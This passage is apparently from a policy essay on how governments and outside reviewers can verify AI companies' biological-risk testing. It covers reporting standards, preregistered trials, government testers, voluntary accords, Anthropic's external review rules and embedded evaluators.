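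Companies also have incentives both to play down the danger and to exaggerate it. A developer that finds little danger avoids extra safeguards, but a reputation for caution has commercial value too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. An alarming result can also advertise a model's power or support rules that burden rivals more. Outsiders therefore cannot correct for these biases by assuming that a company always exaggerates the danger or always plays it down.

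Some evidence exists only in company records. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* covers the September 2026 cases of scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. No trial could have revealed those attempts, and only Anthropic could know how many similar ones it chose not to describe.

### Reporting standards and registered trials

STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers the details of a test that don't need to be secret. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits, and responds to the finding that existing model reports often lack the detail outsiders need to judge a test. A report that follows the standard explains six things: why the test is relevant to a threat, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model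 scored, how people or other models scored, and how the company interpreted the result. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can acknowledge that it was left out.

A reporting standard would have to overcome large differences in what companies publish about biological testing. In their June 2025 review of eight companies, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any. A reporting standard cannot help with a test that a company never ran. A developer can also report a weak test perfectly, so a high transparency score is not evidence that a model is safe.

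Registering a trial before it begins fixes the measure in advance and prevents researchers from hiding the trial. Suppose a model helps beginners, and a developer runs three small trials, each with a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The chance that at least one finds nothing is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A developer free to publish only that trial could usually produce a reassuring null result. If it had registered all three, officials could ask for the others. If the plan is sensitive, the developer could lodge a sealed copy with a government institute and publish only the date, the sample size and the result that would trigger action.

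### Letting someone else look

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of real plots and ask models questions that no company would want to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both test leading models. Ho and Berg would trust outside testers such as these more than the developers, but they note that outsiders may not get access to a model before its release and that some of their reports do not name the models tested. Officials can use results for unnamed models to judge how fast the technology is advancing, but not to decide about a particular product.

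The government can also keep its own standards secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the text was still unreleased. Participating developers may know what the testers require, but citizens and most scientists cannot tell whether a model that passed met a demanding standard or an easy one.

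The White House has since encouraged companies to open themselves to checks. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary, so a company that disliked an auditor's findings could stop cooperating.

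Anthropic's policy has unusually detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it for income. They see its risk report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They also tell the public whether the hidden passages matter to any disagreement they have with the company. This comes close to what 1a3orn wanted, since a critic can examine the secret evidence and report on it without revealing it.

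The weakness of the rules is that they require a full review only if a model can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public report leaves out important information. Biological danger alone, however serious, does not trigger one. The trust that oversees Anthropic can request a review in other cases, and the company can arrange one voluntarily, as it did when MCNAIR assessed its conclusions about chemical and biological risk in Claude Mythos 5.1. Officials who want to rely on such reviews would need to require them before the release of any model near a biological threshold.

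Amodei's November essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators. An embedded evaluator could notice problems that a reviewer of a finished report might miss, such as a filter that was off or an unwelcome trial that the company had abandoned. Evaluators would need protection from dismissal and a right to speak to officials, or the company could control what they passed on.

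Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. No law required the pause or specifies what evidence the company must have before ending it.
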